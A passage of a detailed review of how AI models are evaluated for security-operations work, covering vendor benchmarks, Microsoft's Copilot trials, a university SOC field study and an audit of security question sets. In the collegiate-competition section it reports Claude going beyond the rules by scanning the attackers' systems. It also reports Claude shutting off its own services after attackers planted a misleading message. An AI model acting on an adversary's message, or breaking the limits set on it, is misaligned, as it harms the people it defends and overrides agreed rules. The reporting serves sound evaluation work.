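GPT-4 may well have been the best of these models anyway. It also led at extracting details such as computer names, where writing style hardly matters. Sophos could have tested how much of the lead was real by having analysts write some references from scratch and checking whether the gap remained.

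The sample outputs are more informative than the similarity scores. GPT-4's summary was accurate but a little wordy. Llama 2 70B found all the technical details but did not mention that the account had been locked. One of AI21 Labs' models repeated the same ATT&CK technique three times, and MPT-30B did not follow the template and wrote a single paragraph. Code Llama 34B, which had tied for second place at writing queries, mostly copied the event data and invented some of it. Sophos still calls it a competitive choice for a SOC assistant, which makes sense only if the assistant is used just for writing queries.

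### Rating severity with five labels

The third task was to rate an incident as critical, high, medium, low or informational. Sophos had more than 3,300 past cases, each with its initial and final severity. The prompt defined each label. In one version, the model also received three examples chosen for their similarity to the case.

No model reached 30% accuracy in either version, and Sophos concludes that none did meaningfully better than random guessing. Picking one of five labels at random is correct 20% of the time on average, and with 3,300 cases the margin of error is less than two percentage points. A model that scored close to 30% would therefore have beaten random guessing, but not by enough to be useful.

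A better comparison is with a program that always gives the most common label. In the threat-level test by Wang and colleagues, always answering "low" was right 68% of the time. Sophos doesn't say how many of its cases had each label, so readers can't work out the same figure for its test. If 40% of the cases were "medium", for example, every language model in Sophos's test did worse than a program that always answers "medium".

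For comparison, Sophos trained XGBoost, a conventional classifier that combines many small decision trees. Its only inputs were the type of alert and the severity that the detection rule had assigned. Such a classifier can learn, for instance, that analysts usually downgrade a certain type of alert. A general language model doesn't have this information about Sophos's analysts unless someone supplies it. When Sophos used embeddings from GPT-3, which turn the alert data into numbers, accuracy reached 50%.

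The language models also lost marks for not answering in the required format. Some repeated the event data or added instructions to the prompt, and others wrote a program that would output a label. Current models follow formats far better, so the same test today would measure their judgement more accurately. They would still lack the habits and priorities behind the company ratings they have to match.

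### Simbian's 2025 leaderboard

Simbian's AI SOC LLM Leaderboard came out on 12 June 2025, ten months before the company's threat-hunting benchmark. According to Security Boulevard's *Simbian Advances the AI Frontier With Industry’s First Benchmark*, it has 100 scenarios, each following an attack through all its stages. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek carried out investigations from the first alert to the final report in a laboratory that imitates a company's network. Each model completed between 61% and 67% of the tasks.

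The six-point range is too narrow to rank the models confidently. If each scenario counted once, a score of 64% would have a margin of error of about nine points. Each scenario probably contains several tasks, which would reduce the margin, but by less than if the tasks were unrelated, because an early mistake in an investigation can cause later ones.

SecurityInfoWatch reports that Simbian nevertheless recommended generalist models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet over Claude Sonnet 4, which it considered a coding specialist, and Claude Opus 4, which it considered a specialist in logical reasoning. It also found little difference between ordinary models and those that reason at length before answering. The similar scores fit that finding, but supporting the recommendation would take a larger gap than six points, or many more scenarios.

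Every model ran inside Simbian's own product, the AI SOC Agent, which divides an investigation into clearly defined tasks. This may be why the scores were so close. If the product already determines which records to fetch and which questions the model must answer about them, a stronger model has fewer opportunities to outperform a weaker one.

Igor Kozlov, who leads Simbian's AI work, told Security Boulevard that a model can't simply be plugged into a SOC and needs a framework around it. The ALERT-BENCH results make this plausible. But the published accounts of Simbian's leaderboard don't include scores for the same models without Simbian's agent, so readers can't tell how much the agent helps.

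Simbian also uses the 100 scenarios to develop the agent. Its engineers change the design, rerun the test and see at once whether the score has improved. This is a sensible way to build a product, but over time the agent will fit those scenarios more closely, and perhaps also the models that the engineers use most. Kozlov says that Simbian didn't adjust or coach the models beforehand, but a model that happens to work well with the agent's existing instructions could still have an advantage.

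### GreyNoise's recorded attacks

The GreyNoise AI Cyber Index, launched on 12 November 2026, covers 46 models and 145 problems. The answer key comes from eight years of recorded attacks on systems exposed to the internet, including the files and commands involved. GreyNoise says more than 100,000 defenders use the same labelled data.

The problems cover three tasks. In Network Detections and File Detections, the model writes a rule to detect malicious traffic or files. In Attack Forensics, it returns a list of evidence from an attack. GreyNoise tests the rule or list against its recordings and compares the result with its labels.

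This way of scoring avoids a weakness of CTI-REALM, where a language model judges part of each rule. A rule that looks professional but detects nothing will fail when GreyNoise runs it. However, the test can penalise rules that are too broad only if the recordings include enough ordinary visitors. Suppose an attack always requests a certain page on a web server and adds a random code to the address. A rule that includes the code from one example will catch only that example. If the rule looks only for the page, it will catch every such attack but also flag ordinary visitors to that page.

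GreyNoise's data are best suited to attacks that arrive from the internet, such as attempts to exploit the NetScaler flaw. Someone using the payroll clerk's stolen login would leave most traces in the company's own sign-in and email records, which a network for observing internet attacks doesn't collect. A good result on the index is therefore better evidence that a model can write rules for exposed servers than that it can investigate a hijacked account.

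GreyNoise's customers are a useful check on its labels, because a wrong label may lead them to block legitimate traffic and draw complaints. Answers that a language model wrote for a single benchmark get no such scrutiny. Still, a model that disagrees with a GreyNoise label for a good reason will lose marks.

The index reports refusal rates as well as performance, time and cost. Refusals have distorted other defensive tests, including SECURE. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 50 problems and solves 27 of the other 30, so that it scores 90% on the problems it attempted but 54% overall. The 54% figure is the better guide for a SOC unless it can get the provider to relax its safeguards, in which case the 90% figure is better.

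Cost matters less for writing detection rules than for triaging alerts. A rule needs writing only once, and the SIEM can then run it for years without a language model. A SOC could reasonably pay several dollars for a good rule, but the same price per alert would make triage unaffordable. More expensive models also aren't always better. Antipov reports that on the capture-the-flag part of Cisco's Sec-ACE, the average cost per task ranged from six cents to $3.84. The cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, solved 63.4% of the tasks, more than any of the three most expensive.

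Small differences on the index may be due to chance. If the 145 problems are divided evenly among the tasks, each task has about 48. A score of 75% on 48 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With 46 models in the comparison, the top scorer has probably also had some luck.

### An index of finding and fixing flaws

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its own Cyber Index on 25 September, with IBM, Nvidia, the web-hosting company Vercel and the start-up Collinear AI as partners. The announcement describes it as an index of cyber defence, but all three parts concern flaws in source code:

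| Part | Source | What the model does | Are the tasks public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench-AA | Collinear AI | Finds a flaw in a real open-source project, given a description of the area of concern, and patches it without breaking anything (120 tasks) | No |
| DeepsecBench-AA | Vercel | Finds flaws in open-source applications, with expert-verified findings as the answer key | No |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Berkeley RDI, a university research centre | Finds, reproduces and patches memory errors in programs written in C or C++ (131 tasks) | Drawn from an open set of 920 |

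The memory errors are the same general kind as the NetScaler flaw. Artificial Analysis took one task from each project so that a single large project can't dominate the result. It doesn't ask any model to build a working exploit, but some providers' safeguards still block some tasks. The main chart shows these "safety blocks" separately from successes.

Collinear AI designed its tasks so that remembering a published fix isn't enough. In one task, the model must repair the code that cancels login tokens so that cancelled tokens stop working. The documented flaw affects certain paths through the code, and Collinear AI added another vulnerable path. The company reports that three of four leading agents fixed the documented paths, missed the new one and got no credit. All-or-nothing marking is appropriate here because an attacker needs only one vulnerable path. The result suggests that the three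 agents recognised a familiar flaw but didn't check where else it occurred.

*CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026) announced a new version of Collinear AI's benchmark on 3 November, less than six weeks after the index came out. Anyone comparing scores needs to know which version each score comes from.

DeepsecBench-AA's answer key contains the flaws that experts have confirmed, but real software may have others. A model that finds a genuine flaw missing from the key gets no credit for it and may lose marks for a false alarm. If the test were open, the model's developer could point to the line of code and ask for a correction.

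None of this tests whether a model can judge an alert or reconstruct an attack. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* argues that defenders also need to investigate incidents, write detection rules and hunt for attackers that existing rules have missed. CrowdStrike sells services for this work, but the criticism is fair, and Artificial Analysis plans to add incident response to its index. Until it does, a SOC shouldn't choose a model for triage based on this ranking.

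### What each company discloses

The four companies differ in how much they reveal and in what they stand to gain:

| Test | What the company has published | What an outsider can check | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | The method, the structure of the prompts, some scores and partly hidden sample summaries | Whether the scoring method makes sense, but not the incidents, reference summaries or severity labels | A service that monitors customers' systems |
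| Simbian's 2025 leaderboard | The number of scenarios, the range of scores and some general findings | Very little beyond whether the conclusions follow from those scores | The agent that ran every model |
| GreyNoise | Performance, refusals, time and cost for 46 models, with an outline of the scoring | How the models compare on the published measures, but not the labels, without access to GreyNoise's data | The labelled data behind the answer key |
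| Artificial Analysis | A methodology, a live ranking and the cost per task | The dataset behind one of the three parts | Data and research on AI models |

Simbian has the most direct commercial interest, because its leaderboard supports the claim that models need a product like Simbian's. GreyNoise has no obvious reason to prefer one model to another, although it benefits if readers come to treat its data as the standard for judging them. The same is true of Sophos, which disclosed that its scoring had accidentally favoured GPT-4. Artificial Analysis sells no security products, but IBM and Nvidia, which both publish language models, advised it on the scope and method of its index. There is no evidence that this affected the results, but it is another reason to let outsiders examine the two parts of the index that are private.

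Simbian told Security Boulevard in 2025 that it planned to open more of its leaderboard and share details of the method. It has since disclosed more about its 2026 hunting benchmark, but those disclosures don't make the 2025 scores easier to check.

Companies with security businesses can still publish their tests. CrowdStrike helped Meta publish CyberSOCEval, and Microsoft released ExCyTIn-Bench. Cisco has opened the code of Sec-ACE, including the part on repairing flaws, which overlaps with the Artificial Analysis index. Antipov reports that a language model grades each repair and that, where suitable checks exist, Cisco also tests whether the program still works and whether the patch stops a known exploit. Because the code is open, outsiders can examine how the test produced a grade.

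A SOC can also reuse the design of a closed test without seeing the test's data. If its case records include the first and final severity of each incident, it can use them to repeat Sophos's third task with current models. It can also count how often each severity label occurs, to check whether a model does better than always giving the most common one.

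## Trials with working security teams and live competitions

A SOC can rerun Sophos's severity task on its own cases to measure how often a model agrees with its analysts, but this won't show whether those analysts would work faster or miss fewer attacks with the model's help. That requires trials with people, and most of the published ones come from Microsoft, whose employees tested the company's own assistant, Security Copilot.

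### The first Security Copilot trials

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials, one with 149 novices in October 2023 and one with 147 security professionals that winter. All participants used Microsoft's Defender software to investigate a ransomware attack and a fraud through a hijacked mailbox. Half of them, chosen at random, could also use Copilot. Random assignment should have made the two halves alike in everything else, so a difference in their results is good evidence that Copilot caused it.

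| | Professionals: without → with Copilot | Novices: without → with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (points out of 15) | 9.07 → 9.74 | 7.15 → 9.67 |
| Key facts in a written summary (out of 15) | 4.7 → 7.0 | 5.9 → 10.6 |
| Time saved at equal accuracy | 23% | 26% |

With Copilot, the professionals were 7% more accurate and the novices 35% more accurate. Novices with Copilot scored slightly higher than professionals without it. But the professionals took 26% longer to choose a response to the attack when they used Copilot, probably because the task was short and Copilot often needed more than 20 seconds to open.

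The written summaries are weaker evidence. Copilot users could paste in a summary that Copilot had written, so the score partly measures Copilot alone. The language model that counted the key facts was not told to look for invented ones. Unaided novices also included more key facts than unaided professionals, so the count is a poor measure of expertise.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks closely matched Copilot's features and that the professionals had none of their usual tools. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes the work as a vendor's evaluation of its own product, without independent replication. Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time, so the size of the effect is mainly of historical interest.

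One finding that has aged better is that users' own estimates of time saved are unreliable. The novices believed that Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but those without it finished only five minutes later. Some of the novices without Copilot had given up early, which made the gap smaller.

Later Microsoft trials covered IT administration. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) found that Copilot made 181 freelancers 35% more accurate and 30% faster at tasks such as working out why a login had failed. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tested an agent that suggests rules for who may log in and under what conditions. The 162 administrators in that trial were 48% more accurate and 43% faster with the agent.

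The speed comparison in these trials is adjusted for accuracy. Administrators with the agent took 40.4 minutes and those without it took 61.9, a saving of 35%. The researchers then estimated that the second group would have needed about 71 minutes to be as accurate as the first, which raises the saving to 43%. The estimate relies on the relationship between time and accuracy among people without the agent. If the slower ones scored better because they were more careful, extra time would not have helped the others as much.

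### Resolution times in live operations

A laboratory trial can't show whether a tool helps with a SOC's real incidents. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 adopters of Security Copilot with 88 similar non-adopters, using records of 95,522 incidents. In the third month after adoption, the adopters' average time to resolve an incident was 30% shorter. There was no significant difference in the first two months.

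Teams may need time to learn a new tool, but the result could also be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.049, meaning that a gap this large would occur about one time in 20 if Copilot made no difference. Over three independent months, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The months share the same customers, so the real figure is probably somewhat lower.

The study's researchers did not randomly assign companies to use Copilot. A company that buys it may also be hiring analysts or improving its detection rules, and the researchers say such unobserved differences prevent them from identifying the cause. Microsoft writes in a marketing sheet that organisations using Copilot "report" a 30% reduction, but the figure comes from the researchers' statistical comparison.

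*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 378 adopters, found 23% fewer alerts per incident and 68% fewer reopened incidents. These associations weaken under the paper's robustness checks and, as in the earlier study, do not establish that adoption caused the improvements.

### When the assistant is wrong

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most informative Microsoft trial. The agent classifies emails that employees have reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 outside analysts each sorted 25 real emails into malicious and harmless. One group worked without the agent. Another saw its verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had produced it.

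Analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent as they did without it. Most of the gain comes from how rare such emails were. Only 11 of the 93 emails were malicious, and the agent had judged all 93 correctly. Analysts who read only the emails a perfect agent flags find about 8.5 times as many malicious emails per email read. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. With 20% malicious emails and a less accurate agent, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

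The agent had made no mistakes, so Bono added some by attaching false verdicts and plausible reasons to real emails. The analysts who had the agent knew that about 5% of its "not malicious" verdicts were wrong.

| The email | The agent's verdict | Analysts correct without the agent (%) | Analysts correct with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 82 | 88 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 65 | 86 |
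| Harmless | Malicious | 52 | 46 |
| Malicious | Harmless | 83 | 54 |

The first and third differences could be due to chance, but the last could not. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those who worked alone. A benchmark that tests only the model can't measure this effect, because the mistake involves both the analyst and the model.

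Bono concludes that analysts gain little from checking emails the agent has cleared, and Microsoft's product closes those emails automatically. But the analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had missed, and automatic closure would let all of those through. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reported emails, of which 118 are malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. It clears 882 emails, including 24 attacks. Analysts who checked all 882 would catch about 13 of those attacks and spend roughly 26 hours, if each email takes 1.8 minutes. (The paper labels this time as seconds, but its totals only make sense in minutes.) That is about two hours per attack caught, which may be worthwhile for a bank but not for a small firm.

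*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study from outside Microsoft, also examined such reliance. Participants looked for phishing emails or network intrusions, first alone and then with a language model. Poorly calibrated confidence can make people rely on the model too much, according to the study. Because everyone worked alone first, practice may explain some of any improvement.

### An assistant in a university's SOC

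There seems to be no independent randomised trial in a working SOC. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent evidence. It is a field study in which two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's SOC for 14 months and helped build an assistant. The assistant searches the SIEM, looks up addresses, identifies a device's owner and drafts a report. It mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model running on a machine inside the SOC. Six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 tickets.

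At first, analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in more than four weeks. The information it gathered was correct, but they couldn't tell a real lookup from an invented one without repeating it. The researchers then made the assistant attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted, and by the last four weeks analysts were using it on 48% of tickets. Other changes and growing familiarity may have contributed to the increase. A test that scores only the assistant's answers would have missed the analysts' difficulty in verifying them. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier explainable-AI tool that analysts seldom used and that didn't improve their accuracy.

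The analysts used some or all of the draft's text in their final report on 98 tickets, but agreed with the draft's verdict on only 72. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students on this network often set up these tunnels, but none of the assistant's tools provided that information.

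Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, against an estimated 15 by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, against an estimated 8 by hand for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, so they may be too long. But the times without the assistant are the analysts' own estimates, which the Copilot trial gives good reason to distrust, and the analysts may have chosen tickets that suited the tool.

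The study also couldn't measure a miss rate, because nobody independently re-examined the tickets. The assistant called 38 of them harmless. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed far more attacks than those who worked alone.

### The UK government's pilot

The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran a pilot with frontier models in 2026. Teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month to search their public code for weaknesses, with help from the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, excluding staff time.

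One weakness, in a repository behind an important digital service, let an outsider run commands on the system that tests and deploys the code by posting a specially written comment. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. Some of the 407 were already known and had other protections. The case study doesn't say how many were new, or how many ordinary scanners would have found.

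The case study warns that a high benchmark score "does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities". This is sensible, but the pilot didn't test it, because it reports no benchmark scores to compare with the findings. The case study also concludes that the choice of model matters less than how a team uses it, but it doesn't give results for each model. The pilot was about finding flaws in code, so it gives no evidence about triage or incident investigation.

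### Claude in collegiate competitions

In the US Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams run a simulated company's network and keep its services working while human experts attack it. They also have to complete business tasks. Anthropic has entered teams made up of Claude agents:

| Event | Claude's place | Differences from the student teams |
|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | Attackers targeted Claude less aggressively |
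| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | No physical devices, such as cameras, to defend |
| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | No camera, thermal printer or industrial control panel |
| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | Up to 32 agents against eight students per team |

The 2025 results come from Anthropic, which also describes a failure that a benchmark would be unlikely to test for. One server displayed an animated aquarium whenever anyone logged in. The drawings of fish filled Claude's context window, and after each automatic summary Claude lost track of its attempt to log in.

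*Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) is a detailed account of the 2026 regional by a volunteer attacker who used their own Claude-based system. As a defender, Claude kept fewer services running than most student teams. By Qweary's estimate, it completed more business tasks than all the other teams combined, but the organisers judged over half of its responses nonsensical, invented or incomplete. The students also had help from Claude, because Anthropic had given each team $100 of Claude credit.

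Claude found a backdoor account that Qweary had planted as a decoy, but the attackers had more important means of access elsewhere. On a benchmark question about backdoor accounts, that answer would have counted as correct. The attackers also sent Claude a message suggesting that it check its own services for tampering. After they took down its router, Claude began shutting those services off, apparently because of the message. A test based on recorded logs can't measure this behaviour, because it has no opponent who can adapt to the defender or lie to it. Claude also broke the rules by scanning the attackers' systems.

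*AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (The Star, 2026) reports that Claude faced two dedicated attackers at the national final, both relying heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each team had two to four dedicated attackers, according to *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026), so a team's rank depends partly on who attacked it. Claude still finished ahead of four of the country's ten best student teams, but the four results are too different to show a trend.

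### Why so few models face these tests

The phishing trial needed about 56 analysts per group to test one agent. Testing all 46 models listed in GreyNoise's index this way would take more than 2,500 analysts. Microsoft's trials compare work done with and without Copilot, which helps a buyer decide whether to use Copilot but not which model to choose.

Trials in live SOCs compare models even less. Banstola and colleagues offered three models, but analysts tried a different one on only one of the 108 tickets. The researchers ruled out a controlled experiment to minimise disruption to the SOC's work, and they kept changing the assistant as analysts asked for improvements. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) lists two earlier studies of language models used in SOCs, each also confined to one organisation.

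Outsiders can't repeat the university study on the same data because a non-disclosure agreement covers the tickets. Publishing the assistant's instructions would also reveal which records the SOC checks and where its blind spots are. The UK pilot avoided much of this problem by using code that was already public, but a SOC's telemetry rarely is. Competitions are also hard to repeat, because even if the organisers rebuilt the same network, the attackers would already know how the defenders had behaved.

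## Audits of the benchmarks themselves

Outsiders can rerun an open question set to check whether its scores hold up, but they can't repeat a competition or a trial in a working SOC. In September 2026, Berriche and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute published an audit of eight such question sets. They put 48,662 questions to 10 models: two commercial models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four open general-purpose models, and four open models trained further for security work.

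The eight benchmarks are CTIBench, AthenaBench, SECURE, CyberMetric, SecBench, SecEval, RedSage-Bench and MMLU-CS, the 100 computer-security questions from a well-known general-knowledge test. None of them requires an agent to search logs, so the audit doesn't cover tests like ExCyTIn-Bench.

### How an answer becomes a score

It is easy to read a score as a fact about the model. Berriche and colleagues treat it as the product of five steps, any of which can change it. CTIBench's root-cause task, which asks for the type of a software flaw, works like this:

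1. **Data:** the test supplies a description of a flaw and a correct answer, such as CWE-79.
2. **Prompt:** the instructions tell the model to put only the CWE number on its last line.
3. **Inference:** the model writes until it finishes, hits a length limit or produces some text that the harness treats as a signal to stop.
4. **Extraction and scoring:** a program looks for a CWE number in the reply and compares it with the key.
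5. **Aggregation:** a program turns the 1,000 verdicts into a percentage.

The score is S = A(E(I(m, P(D)))), where the capital letters on the right are the five steps, from the data (D) to the aggregation (A), and m is the model, which is used only in step I.

Benchmark papers often leave the other steps unclear. Berriche and colleagues list nine settings that affect a score, such as the length limit and the rule for unreadable answers, or 72 across the eight benchmarks. The documentation omits 36 of these, and the documentation and released code disagree on another eight, so someone who relies on the documentation alone has to guess 44.

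### Three scores that went badly wrong

The audit found 15 kinds of fault. Stop rules had their largest effect in RedSage-Bench, where the released code ends a reply at the first line break. That works for a model that replies with a single letter. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and its reasoning contains a line break, so the harness cut it off before it answered and it scored 0.0%. It scored 85.9% when Berriche and colleagues removed the stop rule, gave the model enough room to finish and discarded the reasoning before marking.

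SecEval limits replies to five tokens (word fragments). The researchers ran GPT-5.4 through a service that requires a limit of at least 16, so the service rejected all 2,189 requests. SecEval's code then stored the error messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D. About seven of the letters it found happened to be correct, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

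The third fault raised a score. On CTIBench's root-cause task, Gemma-4 gave only two replies out of 1,000 in which the program could find a CWE number. Some of the others just repeated a number over and over. Both readable answers were right, and CTIBench's scoring leaves unreadable ones out:

- Correct answers ÷ readable answers: 2 ÷ 2 = 100%
- Correct answers ÷ all questions: 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2%

Neither figure says much about Gemma-4's knowledge of software flaws. It scored 70.9% once the researchers had repaired the procedure.

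AthenaBench's severity task also ignores unreadable answers. When Berriche and colleagues rescored it by counting each unreadable answer as 10 points off, the largest possible error on the CVSS scale, Gemma-4's score fell from 85.4% to zero. This correction is harsh. A wrong but readable answer is almost never 10 points off, so the rule penalises a formatting failure more than a bad guess. If a model gave perfect answers for half the flaws and unreadable ones for the rest, AthenaBench would report 100%, but the new rule would give an average error of 5 points and a score of 1 − 5 ÷ 7.7 = 35%.

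Other faults depend on choices that a reader would never see in a table of results:

| Benchmark and model | The choice | Score one way (%) | Score the other way (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric, Primus-Merged | The code's default settings, or the more random ones in the paper | 17.2 | 57.2 |
| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | The whole reply must match the key, or only its beginning | 0.3 | 80.0 |
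| RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 | The model writes an answer, or the harness picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability | 45.7 | 86.6 |
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | The same choice | 85.9 | 59.2 |

The second row compares two readings of the same replies. Primus-Merged usually gave the right letter and then carried on writing.

These are extreme cases, and anyone who saw a leading model score 0.3% would suspect the test. Typical effects are much smaller, with a median gap of 1.3 percentage points between extraction rules and 2.8 between written answers and probabilities. Gaps of that size are more likely to go unnoticed, but they are large enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

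### Why similar tasks rank models differently

CTIBench and AthenaBench both test whether models can rate the severity of flaws and name the group behind an attack, but their rankings of the same ten models agree only weakly. Berriche and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.29 means that the two benchmarks order about 29 pairs the same way and 16 the opposite way.

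The different severity rankings on CTIBench and AthenaBench are better explained by how their programs find the answer than by how they report scores. CTIBench's program takes the last severity vector anywhere in the reply, while AthenaBench's looks only at the final answer line. When Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same CTIBench replies, the rules disagreed in 30.4% of the cases where at least one of them found a vector. The audit attributes the difference in rankings to the measures, because CTIBench reports the average error in points, where lower is better, and AthenaBench reports a percentage, where higher is better. But a smaller average error always gives a higher percentage, so the choice of measure can't change the rankings.

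In the original scores, RedSage-Qwen3, a small security model, ranks third on CTIBench's severity task and eighth on AthenaBench's. Using the same harness for both doesn't remove all such differences. With it, GPT-OSS comes last on CTIBench but in the top half on AthenaBench. The two tests have different flaws, and some models may handle one set of flaws better than the other.

For attribution, CTIBench can also give credit for naming a related group. For one report, Llama 3.3 named Transparent Tribe, which is linked to the correct answer, SideCopy. Llama 3.3 got 22 of the 50 reports right (44%) under strict marking and 35 (70%) with credit for related groups. AthenaBench gives no such credit, and Llama 3.3 scored zero on it under the original procedure.

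### The 95.25% component

Berriche and colleagues examined how much the 23 tasks in the eight benchmarks overlap. They ran a principal component analysis on each model's score on each task, which looks for the single underlying pattern that accounts for the most variation in the scores. One pattern accounted for 95.25% of the variation. The researchers conclude that most of the tasks just separate strong models from weak ones, so adding more tasks reveals little.

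The figure probably reflects differences in difficulty between tasks instead. The researchers standardised the table by column, and each column is a model, so the pattern describes how scores vary from task to task. With the common harness, every model scores above 85% on CyberMetric and below 9% on CTIBench's technique task. Largely the same tasks are hard for all the models, and that alone would produce one dominant pattern.

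The 95.25% figure is poor evidence that a buyer could replace the 23 tasks with one or two, because in the audit's own results, models that did well on one task often did not do well on others. For example, across the ten models, scores on SECURE's flaw statements had almost no correlation (about −0.07) with scores on CTIBench's root-cause questions.

### What a common harness changed

Berriche and colleagues then built a harness that applies consistent settings to all eight benchmarks but leaves the questions and answer keys alone. GPT-5.4 acts as the judge, finding the answer in each reply and comparing it with the key. The effect on MMLU-CS was dramatic:

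| Model | Type | Original score (%) and rank | Common harness (%) and rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Nemotron | Security | 87 (1st) | 76 (8th) |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | Security | 81 (2nd) | 82 (6th) |
| Foundation-Sec | Security | 80 (3rd) | 76 (9th) |
| Llama 3.3 | General | 78 (4th) | 81 (7th) |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 74 (5th) | 87 (4th) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | General | 70 (6th) | 90 (1st) |
| Primus-Merged | Security | 66 (7th) | 74 (10th) |
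| Gemma-4 | General | 59 (8th) | 90 (2nd) |
| Qwen3.6 | General | 57 (9th) | 88 (3rd) |
| GPT-OSS | General | 36 (10th) | 86 (5th) |

Three security models led the ranking under the original procedure, but under the common harness all four security models ranked below every general model except Llama 3.3. A company that chose a security model because of the original ranking might have been better off with a general one.

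MMLU-CS is the most extreme of the eight benchmarks and also the smallest, with a margin of error of up to 7.5 points per score. But nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. GPT-5.4 was the exception only because the audit's ranking appears to use its repaired SecEval score of 81.4% as the original. The released code produced a score of 0.3%, which would have moved GPT-5.4 from last place to first after the repair.

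The researchers randomly resampled the questions 5,000 times to check whether the choice of questions could explain the changes in ranking. Every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples. The new method of extracting answers from the models' replies doesn't fully explain the changes either. On five of the eight benchmarks, the new prompts and inference settings reordered the models more than the new extraction method did.

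The results don't show that security training is useless. Gemma-4 rose on all eight benchmarks, and each place it gained pushed another model down. Primus-Nemotron also gained places on four of the benchmarks. Its fairest comparison is Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size. With the common harness, the two score within about five points on nearly every task that reports a percentage. Primus-Nemotron has one large advantage: it names the right ATT&CK technique in 53.2% of AthenaBench's scenarios, against 29.4% for Llama 3.3. A team that needs that skill might reasonably choose Primus-Nemotron.

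The common harness may not be fairer, either. Primus-Nemotron scored 11 points lower under it on the same 100 questions, and the audit doesn't establish which score better reflects the model's knowledge. Berriche and colleagues call four of their choices debatable, including counting unreadable answers as wrong and giving no credit for related attack groups. They also ran each model only once in the main comparison, so they can't say how much the scores vary between runs.

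### Errors in the answer keys

A perfect harness still gives wrong scores if the answer key is wrong. To find likely errors, the researchers flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models with readable answers chose the same "wrong" answer. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these against official sources such as MITRE's catalogues and the National Vulnerability Database:

| Verdict | Questions | Share (%) |
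|---|---|---|
| The key is wrong | 238 | 23.8 |
| The key is right | 653 | 65.4 |
| Both the key and the models are wrong | 16 | 1.6 |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1 |

The 23.8% error rate applies only to the flagged questions, those on which the models agreed on an answer other than the key. Errors are much more likely there than elsewhere. Dividing 238 by all 48,662 questions gives 0.5%, but this is not the overall error rate either, because the method misses a faulty key when the models agree with it or split between several other answers. AthenaBench had 795 flagged questions and CyberMetric had none.

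Some errors in the answer keys are simple. One RedSage-Bench question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data, and the key gives 60 instead of 52. Other errors come from the databases that supply the keys. The National Vulnerability Database holds two severity ratings for one flaw in CTIBench. The database's own staff rated the impact high on confidentiality, integrity and availability, while CISA rated it high on availability alone. The flaw's description mentions only denial of service, which supports CISA's rating. CTIBench uses the staff's rating, so a model that reads the description carefully loses marks.

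People checked 50 of GPT-5.4's verdicts and confirmed 46. The method therefore works well for finding questions to recheck, but a benchmark's owner shouldn't use it to change the answer key without human review.

### Reliability, validity and MEQA's checklist

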